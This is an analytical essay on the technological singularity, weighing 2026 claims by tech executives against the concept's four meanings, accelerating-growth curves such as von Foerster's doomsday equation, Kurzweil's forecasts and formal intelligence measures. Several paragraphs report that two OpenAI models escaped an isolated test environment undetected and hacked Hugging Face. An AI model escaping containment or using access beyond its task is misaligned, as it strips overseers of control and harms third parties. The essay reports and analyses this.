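# The technological singularity: forecast, inevitability claim and cultural story

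## What "the singularity" means and who says it is coming

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Mathematicians developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century. Science fiction writers and futurists spread it from the 1980s on, nearly always placing it decades away. In 2026 several heads of technology companies began to describe it as already happening.

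ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said on a podcast released on 25 July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed-off computing environment during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Altman gave little argument for his remark. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he said AI had advanced along an exponential curve and that no single moment stood out as the tipping point.

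Elon Musk had already posted in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity" (quoted in Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*). In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity" under a post about recent AI advances, including the Hugging Face hack (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious in May, placing humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train on, dismissed the whole discussion as "made up". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports both remarks. In August the heads of the payments company Stripe told investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, announced "The singularity is here" at the annual meetings of the International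 Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

Journalists explaining the singularity have set quite different conditions for it. ABC News describes a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes a turning point when AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* describes AI surpassing human intelligence and improving itself without human input. This is a much more demanding condition than Kahn's, which could be met while AI remained far from surpassing humans or improving itself unaided.

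The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the executives has defined the term. This is fair to Altman and Musk but less fair to Stripe's founders, who conceded that the word is vague but said what change they meant, a shift in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the rate at which new firms appear.

### Four meanings

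In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini cite a 2013 survey by Anders Sandberg that found nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Four meanings cover most uses of the word.

The oldest meaning of "the singularity" is accelerating change. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. Von Neumann thought this was leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark concerns technology in general and doesn't mention thinking machines. Fisher and Severini point to an earlier example, the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

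Von Neumann's word comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a function has a singularity where it breaks down, usually because its value grows toward infinity. For example, 1/(T − t), where t is the time and T is a fixed date, grows past every bound as t approaches T and has no value at T. An exponential curve never does this. It multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so a quantity that doubles each year has no special date on its curve.

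In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, the intelligence explosion. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected successive improvements to leave human intelligence far behind. Writers now use three terms that Good did not have. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all of them. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which are then better at building AI themselves.

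Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, gave the word its third sense, a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote in 1983, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He returned to the subject in a 1993 paper for NASA that predicted superhuman machines within thirty years. By a singularity he meant there that people would have to throw out their old models of the world because new rules would govern it, on the reading in Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*

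Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, describes the singularity as a merger of people with machines. He set out this version in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. He derives it from a general law of exponential progress, expects human-level AI by 2029, and says that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold by merging with the intelligence we have created".

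Popular accounts tend to treat these as parts of one event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, objected in 2007 that they conflict. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman intelligence and gives dates for what comes after, which nobody could do if Vinge is right that events beyond that point can't be foreseen. Good's explosion would be a sudden upward break in just the kind of smooth trend that Kurzweil relies on. One of the four could also happen alone. For example, biotechnology might speed up change enormously without any machine that outthinks a person, though Vinge would have refused to call that a singularity.

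### The claims of 2026 against each meaning

The 2026 statements are strongest on accelerating change. Clark argued that AI systems have begun to contribute to research in mathematics, physics and biology, and that better AI will lead to discoveries, which will lead to better technology and infrastructure, and in turn to better AI. He also described an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. That is growth of a little over 9 per cent a year, which would be astonishing for a rich country, but China's economy grew at about that pace for three decades and people did not call that a singularity.

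Stripe's evidence is harder to interpret. The company reported that its revenue rose 41 per cent in the first half of the year, and it counts 88 per cent of the firms on a Forbes list of leading AI companies among its customers. A boom in AI start-ups would raise Stripe's revenue, and probably the number of new firms too, even if nothing had changed in the rest of the economy. Marcus, on the other side, reports that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly hiring people again. This is evidence against the idea that machines are taking over work wholesale, but it has little bearing on the speed of science, which is what Clark was talking about.

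Altman's own description is also odd. If progress has followed an exponential with no tipping point, nothing on the curve marks July 2026 as the moment of entry, and he could have made the same announcement in 2016 or 2036. He might reasonably answer that the singularity begins when the effects become large enough to notice, but then its start depends on where one chooses to draw the line. Quiroz-Gutierrez sees the difficulty too, noting that Altman's gradual version lets people take each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

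The intelligence explosion sets a far higher bar. Marcus applies Good's definition by listing ten things that an AI as good as the best human ought to be able to do. The list comes from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and he counts at most two that existing systems can do. The list and the scoring are his own, and he made the count in the summer, before OpenAI announced in September that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. But Good's definition covers "all the intellectual activities", so a few failures are enough to show that AI does not meet it, even if it excels at mathematics.

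Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence. In an article quoted by The Week, they write that asking whether humans or AI are more intelligent "does not compute" because there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing. They argue that AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, "passes human intelligence" has no clear meaning on its own. Their objection does not quite apply to Good's definition, which requires a machine to beat every person at every task, because such a machine would be ahead on any ladder. But it does undermine the habit of treating a high score in one field as a step up a general scale.

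An intelligence explosion also requires recursive self-improvement, in which machines improve machines and people no longer supply the ideas. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the subject respectable, told Business Insider that AI shows the "first stirrings" of this. He added that working with current systems is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because they lack continual learning, the ability to carry what they learn from one job to the next.

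The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is more sceptical in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which he wrote in October, taking the new mathematical results into account. He reviews the systems that people cite as examples of self-improvement. AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, inside a learning framework that its designers had fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some that help to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman grants that these programs alter parts of their own machinery, but he does not see a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence in any of them.

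The evidence from inside the companies is suggestive but incomplete. Anthropic reports that its own models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May, a figure that Telling the Future repeats. That share doesn't show who chose what to build or how much sooner the next model arrived, so it doesn't measure acceleration. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, is supposed to have said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement. The quotation comes from *2027*, in the personal newsletter The Random Archivist, which also says that OpenAI rated a new model "High" for self-improvement in November. The newsletter is a weak source for such large claims, and even it describes Google's researchers and models working together on the next models.

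It is harder to test whether we have reached Vinge's horizon, where prediction breaks down. Marcus does not think foresight has failed yet, but he offers little support beyond an entrepreneur's post on X. Altman's own writing is better evidence for Marcus's view. In his June 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity", he declared, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But he also predicted that AI would produce new scientific insights by 2026 and that robots doing physical work would be commonplace by 2027, dates he would not have given if he thought prediction had broken down.

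Perhaps Altman meant something else by the phrase. A black hole's event horizon is the surface past which nothing can return, whereas Vinge's image was of the centre, where the equations of physics stop making sense. Bostrom also has the surface in mind when he says that someone falling in would glide across it while "everything still seems the same as before". On this picture, an ordinary-looking summer of 2026 is not evidence either way about whether we have passed the point of no return. But if the crossing cannot be felt, it is unclear how Altman could tell that it had happened.

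Many definitions also include loss of control, and the Hugging Face hack is a natural test case for this. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the test environment would be one part of a singularity. The other would be an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Marcus argues much the same and adds that ordinary safeguards, which OpenAI had left off for the test, would have prevented the attack. Both are probably right that this was not a runaway AI. Marcus also says, "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off", but someone has to notice the problem first, and Telling the Future reports that the agents got out of their supposedly isolated environment undetected.

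As for the merger, Marcus says that it has not happened, and none of the executives claims that it has.

### Possible, likely, inevitable

Arguments about the singularity also go wrong when people shift between three claims of different strength. The weakest is that the singularity is possible, meaning that no law of nature and nothing in the concept of intelligence rules it out. Describing one coherent path to it is enough to support this claim. The second is that it is likely, which requires estimating its probability in light of trends, costs and obstacles. The strongest is that it is inevitable, meaning that it will come whatever people decide, and that wars, bans and loss of interest may delay it but cannot stop it. An argument that machines could redesign themselves supports the claim that the singularity is possible but gives almost no support to the claim that it is inevitable.

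The claim that the singularity has already begun does not belong on this scale, because something can happen without having been inevitable. Altman is hard to place on the scale. Fisher and Severini quote him in 2021 describing a coming future as "unstoppable", but on the podcast he spoke of a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another". He was discussing a choice between "AI authoritarianism" and liberty, so he may think that the technology will arrive regardless and that only its politics are undecided.

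Fisher and Severini sort positions in the debate by how certain people are that advanced AI will transform society, regardless of whether they think it would be good or bad. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists treat it as inevitable. The earliest is Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the process leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted and that this was "not important". By 1993 he had added a reason for confidence, which was that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would stop at nothing to build them first. Kurzweil, who has called the singularity "our destiny", is also in this group. So are Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who keeps his distance from the singularity movement but treats exponential growth as beyond doubt.

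Bostrom is their example of a weak transformationalist. He makes the outcome depend on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thinks both are likely but neither is guaranteed.

Fisher and Severini count Theodore Modis and Graeme Snooks as weak sceptics. Both believe in modelling history over very long periods but think the singularity's supporters have used the wrong model. The strong sceptics include the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, who doubted that anyone could build a mind out of anything but biology, or even understand consciousness well enough to try. They also include Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who refuses to forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

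This last group is mixed. If Searle's argument works, machine intelligence in the full sense will never exist. Acemoglu declines to make long forecasts, which is compatible with a singularity in 2060. So "strong" does not mean the same thing on both sides of the table, and a strong sceptic may or may not think a singularity is possible. The critics of 2026 vary in the same way. Marcus allows that superintelligence may arrive some day, most likely not this decade, which makes him a weak sceptic. Klainerman holds that the mind reaches a reality beyond the physical world, which puts him much nearer to Searle.

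Fisher and Severini find three disagreements behind the labels. The first is over whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether anyone could recognise it, the second is over how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and the third is over where technological growth is heading. They picture the third as a race between bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold research up, and innovations, the ideas that get past them. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is a singularity.

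They say none of these questions is open to scientific proof, which seems too strong. Economists already try to measure whether research is getting more expensive, and a machine that clearly did everything a scientist does would settle much of the argument about non-biological intelligence, even if questions about consciousness remained.

### Forecast and story

Kurzweil predicts that certain capabilities will exist by certain years, and readers can check these predictions when the years arrive. He also writes that the spread of order through the universe is the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change, which no measurement can test. Critics have accused him of making a religious argument, and scholars who study the singularity as a cultural narrative often call it a myth. By this they mean a shared story that gives people meaning and direction, and the term does not by itself imply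 that the story is false.

A claim can therefore be both a forecast and a myth. The Moon landings gave many people a story about human destiny, and they also took place. A forecast can also be wrong without ever having been a myth that people lived by. For example, Modis, the singularity's most persistent critic, fitted a curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected the share of users to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising.

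Showing that people benefit from preaching the singularity therefore does not show that it will not happen. If it does happen, they may still have preached it out of self-interest.

The two questions overlap on the evidence. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied instead on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts had themselves absorbed the story, in which case their answers would reflect the assumptions Bostrom meant to avoid. There are some grounds for this suspicion, since in the more recent of the surveys only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run. Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller acknowledged the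 selection problem. But a skewed sample does not prove that the story produced the answers. Testing that would require surveying AI researchers who had never heard of the singularity, and there are probably few left.

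## The argument from accelerating technological change

The oldest argument for a coming singularity holds that technological progress has been accelerating for a very long time and will continue to do so, until the curve of change becomes almost vertical. The argument is easy to state because it doesn't have to explain how a thinking machine would work, but this leaves little support for the premise that the acceleration will continue, beyond the fact that it has so far. The type of acceleration also matters, because several kinds of curve steepen for a while and then behave very differently.

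### Three curves that start out alike

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives equations for three such curves, which differ in a single term. N is the size of the growing quantity, dN/dt is how fast it grows, and T, S and C are constants.

- Exponential: dN/dt = N/T
- Logistic: dN/dt = N/T − N²/S
- Hyperbolic: dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

In the first equation growth is proportional to size, as with compound interest, and the doubling time never changes. The second subtracts a squared term for crowding or exhaustion. The term hardly matters while N is small, but growth slows as N nears a ceiling of S/T, and the result is an S-shaped curve. The third equation adds the squared term, so that size itself speeds up growth. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. (Strictly, only its later part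 is a hyperbola, once the squared term dominates.)

Suppose that N starts at 10 and at first grows by about 10 per cent a year, and that the squared term equals the other term when N reaches 1,000.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| 20 | 69 | 74 | 79 |
| 40 | 355 | 546 | 1,177 |
| 46 | 501 | 995 | 65,636 |

After ten years the three curves differ by less than 4 per cent, which is smaller than the error in most historical statistics. About eight weeks after the last row, the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity. By then the exponential has just passed 1,000 and is still growing at 10 per cent a year, while the logistic is halfway to its ceiling.

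Doubling time is a better guide to which curve a quantity is on than a record of faster and faster growth, which can fit more than one curve. If the doubling time is constant, growth is exponential and no date on the curve is special. If it is lengthening, a ceiling may be near. A singularity in the mathematical sense requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and shrinks fast enough.

### The doomsday equation

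World population is a good test of this kind of reasoning, because people are easier to count than inventions. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. But people communicate and form coalitions, the three argued, so a larger population may solve its problems better, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) explains. On this assumption growth per head rises as population rises. They fitted the idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

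N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is almost inversely proportional to the time left before the end date. Each doubling therefore takes about half of the time that remains. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling was due in about 34 years and the one after that in 17 more, so that infinitely many doublings would fit in before the end of November 2026.

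The end date had a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years, so the exact day meant nothing. Yakovenko calls the choice of 13 November a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out that von Foerster's paper does not give the birthday as the reason, and that the fraction of a year in the end date, 0.87, does fall in mid-November.

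The table below sets the formula's values, in billions, beside the population figures in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | −8% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 | −5% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 | +13% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.79 | +241% |

Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, reports much the same values for 1960, 1990 and 2020, and more than 200 billion for doomsday. That last figure is the formula's value for the start of 2026, and the formula's value grows without limit as the doomsday date approaches. The UN estimates the 2026 population at about 8.3 billion.

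For three decades the formula erred only by underestimating the world's population, which did not fall below the formula's predictions until around 1993. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall as saying that the formula consistently did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. A 1987 follow-up, listed on the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's website, is titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

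But the growth rate had begun to depart from the curve thirty years earlier. On von Foerster's curve the yearly rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.5 per cent in 1960, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The real rate peaked at over 2 per cent in 1963, according to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026), and was below 1 per cent by 2020. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Population had run ahead of the curve in the 1960s, so the slowdown took decades to show in the totals.

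The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains why population growth did not keep accelerating in the Tiroler Tageszeitung article *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. The surge of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once few children were dying, further falls could add little growth. Faster growth would then have required more births, and biology limits how many children a woman can have. Instead, people chose to have fewer children, and surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two.

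Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound and that the mistake was to treat a passing demographic phase as a permanent law. Such extrapolations can overestimate or underestimate growth, depending on the period. He says an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

Yakovenko's data, which begin in 10,000 BCE, support this. One curve fits world population up to about 1700 and, if extended, reaches infinity in 3130. Around the start of the Industrial Revolution, the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and from then on a second curve fits, which reaches infinity in 2030. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. On Yakovenko's figures, someone who fitted the same kind of curve in 1700 would have been wrong by 1,100 years.

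Yakovenko modifies the hyperbola so that it bends over before reaching infinity, and forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its estimate for 2026 is already above Yakovenko's peak, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. His curve matches three centuries of data, but it may still be inaccurate for the next ten years.

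Von Foerster's forecast was conditional. Population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and Pielke reads the paper as showing that it could not. When critics called the work "ridiculous", von Foerster and his two co-authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusions, so they probably meant it as more than a stunt. If a curve has a physical quantity reaching infinity on a fixed date, growth must depart from the curve before then, but the curve does not show what will change or whether the change will be gentle.

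Birchenall extends the warning to artificial intelligence, whose current rate of progress he thinks may be real and important without leading inevitably to endless acceleration. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna on the day itself, 13 November, where the threats discussed included superintelligent computers.

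Ediev, though, thinks the formula's long success may reflect a real feedback loop, in which more people produced more knowledge and better technology, which kept more people alive. The loop broke because richer and better educated people chose smaller families. Family size doesn't limit the number of machines, and a company that wants more can build them. Someone who expects a singularity can therefore argue that AI would restore the loop, but this is an argument about machines, and the curve by itself lends it little support.

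### From Adams's coal to Kurzweil's chips

Henry Adams reasoned in a similar way half a century before von Foerster, with much worse data. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 he based a "Law of Acceleration" on the growth of coal output, and later extended it to "Thought", which he believed advanced as regularly as a body obeying the laws of motion. He had no unit for thought comparable to tons of coal.

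Henry Adams's 1909 essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" divides history into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the same calculation gives roughly 2025. Moving the end of the mechanical phase by a century therefore moved the final date by about as much, and nothing in the evidence required him to choose either year for that boundary.

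Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the most developed version of the argument. He claims that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each technology speeds up the next. His template is Moore's Law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation, first made in 1965, that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. The chip industry also used Moore's Law as a planning target.

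Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits. But engineers then look for a successor that builds on the old technology, and he expects it to improve faster. He calls the result "a cascade of S-curves", and the overall trend is exponential. Computing fits this description well. Mechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the cost of a calculation kept falling.

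Chips can't go on shrinking for ever, but under the cascade another technology takes over when they stop. This requires a successor each time, and in some fields none has appeared. Airliners got faster until the 1960s. Concorde looked like the start of the next curve, but its operators retired it in 2003, and passengers now cross the Atlantic at about the speed they did sixty years ago. Kurzweil could reply that his law covers technology as a whole, but he would then need a broader measure than computations per dollar, which covers only computing.

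His 2001 essay on the law contains a small mathematical model. The model assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This gives dW/dt = aW, where a is a constant, so W grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate g, the equation becomes dW/dt = a·e^(gt)·W. Its solution is an exponential of an exponential, and the doubling time shrinks.

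Even so, W never reaches infinity, because in the long run its doubling times shrink in the proportions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series grows without limit. On von Foerster's curve, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so the doubling times have a finite sum. Kurzweil's law therefore contains no mathematical singularity. His dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger, are points where a rising line crosses a level he chose. A critic who thinks matching the brain takes a thousand times more computation than Kurzweil allows can accept his curve and still expect later dates.

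He also extends the law far beyond computers, back through the evolution of brains and living things to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. This is weaker evidence than the record of progress in computer chips, because the quantity supposed to be growing, order or complexity, becomes harder to measure at each step back.

### Ceilings and milestones

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who believes he has fitted more logistic curves than anyone else, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. He argues that anything that grows under competition, including technology, eventually meets natural limits or diminishing returns. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

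The reply involves a larger concession than it seems to. If progress as a whole also has a ceiling, continued acceleration cannot be a law, and Kurzweil has to show that progress won't reach the ceiling until after 2045. But this doesn't prove Modis right, because a ceiling far above human intelligence would leave room for nearly everything Kurzweil predicts. The dispute depends on the height of the ceiling, which can't be determined from early data. In the example above, a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and a curve with none were practically the same for the first ten years.

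Modis's own failed forecast of internet use shows how hard it is to find a ceiling even in a favourable case. A share of the population must have a maximum, and he already had years of data, yet he put the limit some twenty percentage points below current American use. Smartphones, which took off a few years later, probably contributed to the gap. He did describe the forecast as notional and accept that later data could change the curve. But Fisher and Severini conclude more broadly that when nobody knows whether a maximum exists, as with technology in general, a forecaster who fits an S-curve has assumed the limit he set out to establish.

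Modis also supplied much of the data behind *The Singularity Is Near*, so he and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from shared evidence. Some of that evidence was less exact than a count of transistors. Charts of accelerating history usually plot milestones, such as language, writing, the scientific method and the computer, against the time between each and the next. The gaps shrink towards the present, and the trend points to a date in the near future.

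People choose the milestones, though, and they remember the recent past in more detail. A list with one entry for the taming of fire and separate entries for the telephone, the computer and the internet will show acceleration whatever the true pace of change. Its maker could as easily have split stone tools into a dozen inventions or grouped everything since the telegraph under "electrical communication". In 1909, Adams placed the steep part of the curve in the near future. One fair test would be to ask historians for lists that stop at 1700, 1800 and 1900, and see whether each also produces an imminent singularity.

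Some acceleration is real. Yakovenko's figures, which nobody chose to make a point, show population growth speeding up after 1700. He attributes this to industry and fossil fuels, which makes it a change of pace at a particular time rather than a steady law running through all of history. Graeme Snooks, another sceptic who models the very long run, criticises Kurzweil for extending a past pattern without a model of what drives it.

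### The record of dated forecasts

Forecasters who predicted dates for superhuman machines have mostly been too early. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to appear in the twentieth century. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023, when the best language models were impressive but far from generally superhuman. He also said he would be surprised if such machines appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date has not yet passed.

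Kurzweil is easier to grade because he made so many specific predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he expected computers the size of a tablet or smaller by 2009, which was about right. He expected reports by 2019 that computers had passed the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation), though not yet in rigorous trials, and that was not far off either. But he also expected that by 2019 computers would be largely invisible and would mostly project images straight onto the retina, and that life expectancy would exceed one hundred, when it was about 73 worldwide. In this small sample he did better on what computers could do than on how soon bodies and habits would change, which casts some doubt on his forecast that people will merge with machines by 2045. His date of 2029 for human-level AI has held up much better. It seemed eccentric to many people in 1999, and it is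 now later than the dates that some company heads give.

The singularity could still come after the predicted dates have passed, just as powered flight came after some people had predicted it too early. But the missed dates do affect how far to trust the next one. Pielke sets out conditions for relying on a prediction, and weather forecasters meet all of them, while von Foerster's forecast met none. Two of them are that users should know how accurate such predictions have been, and that outcomes should arrive soon enough for users to compare many forecasts with what happened. A date for the singularity thirty years ahead fails both, since a forecaster may make only one or two such predictions in a career.

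Surveys collect forecasts from many people instead of relying on one, but their respondents may not be representative. The polls behind Bostrom's mid-century estimate drew most of their respondents from the pollsters' own conferences. Fisher and Severini add that people who answer a questionnaire about AGI probably already think AGI is worth discussing. People who consider the topic silly are more likely not to respond, so their forecasts of "never" go uncounted.

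The research group AI Impacts ran a broader survey in 2023, with responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those it had approached. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had produced a date of 2060. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, the even-odds date was 2116. The questions differ, but machines that met the first description could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording. Selection may bias such a survey in one direction, but this gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

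*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems could surpass the best human programmers in early 2027 and become superintelligent by about the end of that year. Part of the supporting analysis extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, as on von Foerster's curve. That period is ten times as long as the first doubling. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the doublings are getting shorter, which a few years of data can barely settle.

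AI 2027 did at least make predictions that anyone could check within months. Early in 2026, the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace. At that pace, AI would overtake human programmers about a year later than forecast, a modest error beside Good's or Vinge's. But these results cover only the first part of the forecast, before AI is supposed to start speeding up its own development.

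## Whether intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing

Every curve in the argument from acceleration must measure some quantity. Von Foerster counted people, and Moore counted components. A forecast that machines will pass human intelligence and keep going needs a scale of intelligence that extends well above the human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that an intelligence explosion needs one too. If minds can't be ranked on a single scale, then whatever is growing exponentially can't be intelligence.

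The two philosophers find this picture in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a machine starts far below the human baseline, matches one person, then all of humanity combined, and keeps improving. The picture assumes that one mind can be more intelligent than another overall, and that humans are well short of the maximum. Talking about how fast intelligence grows also assumes that differences in intelligence have sizes.

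### Two definitions

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter made the most ambitious attempt to supply such a scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. An environment answers each action with a new observation and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. A chess game fits this description, and so does a guessing game with coins. The formula is

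Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where Υ is the intelligence of agent π, and the sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer program can describe. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale that stops at 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

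Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits, and its next value is 58, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it picks up simple regularities in almost every environment.

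The formula ranks any two agents without mentioning humans, as the singularity argument requires. But on this measure intelligence can't grow without limit. No score can exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and the reward in each environment never exceeds 1. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody knows how far humans are below that maximum, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

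The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. And K depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language shifts K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But a shift of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

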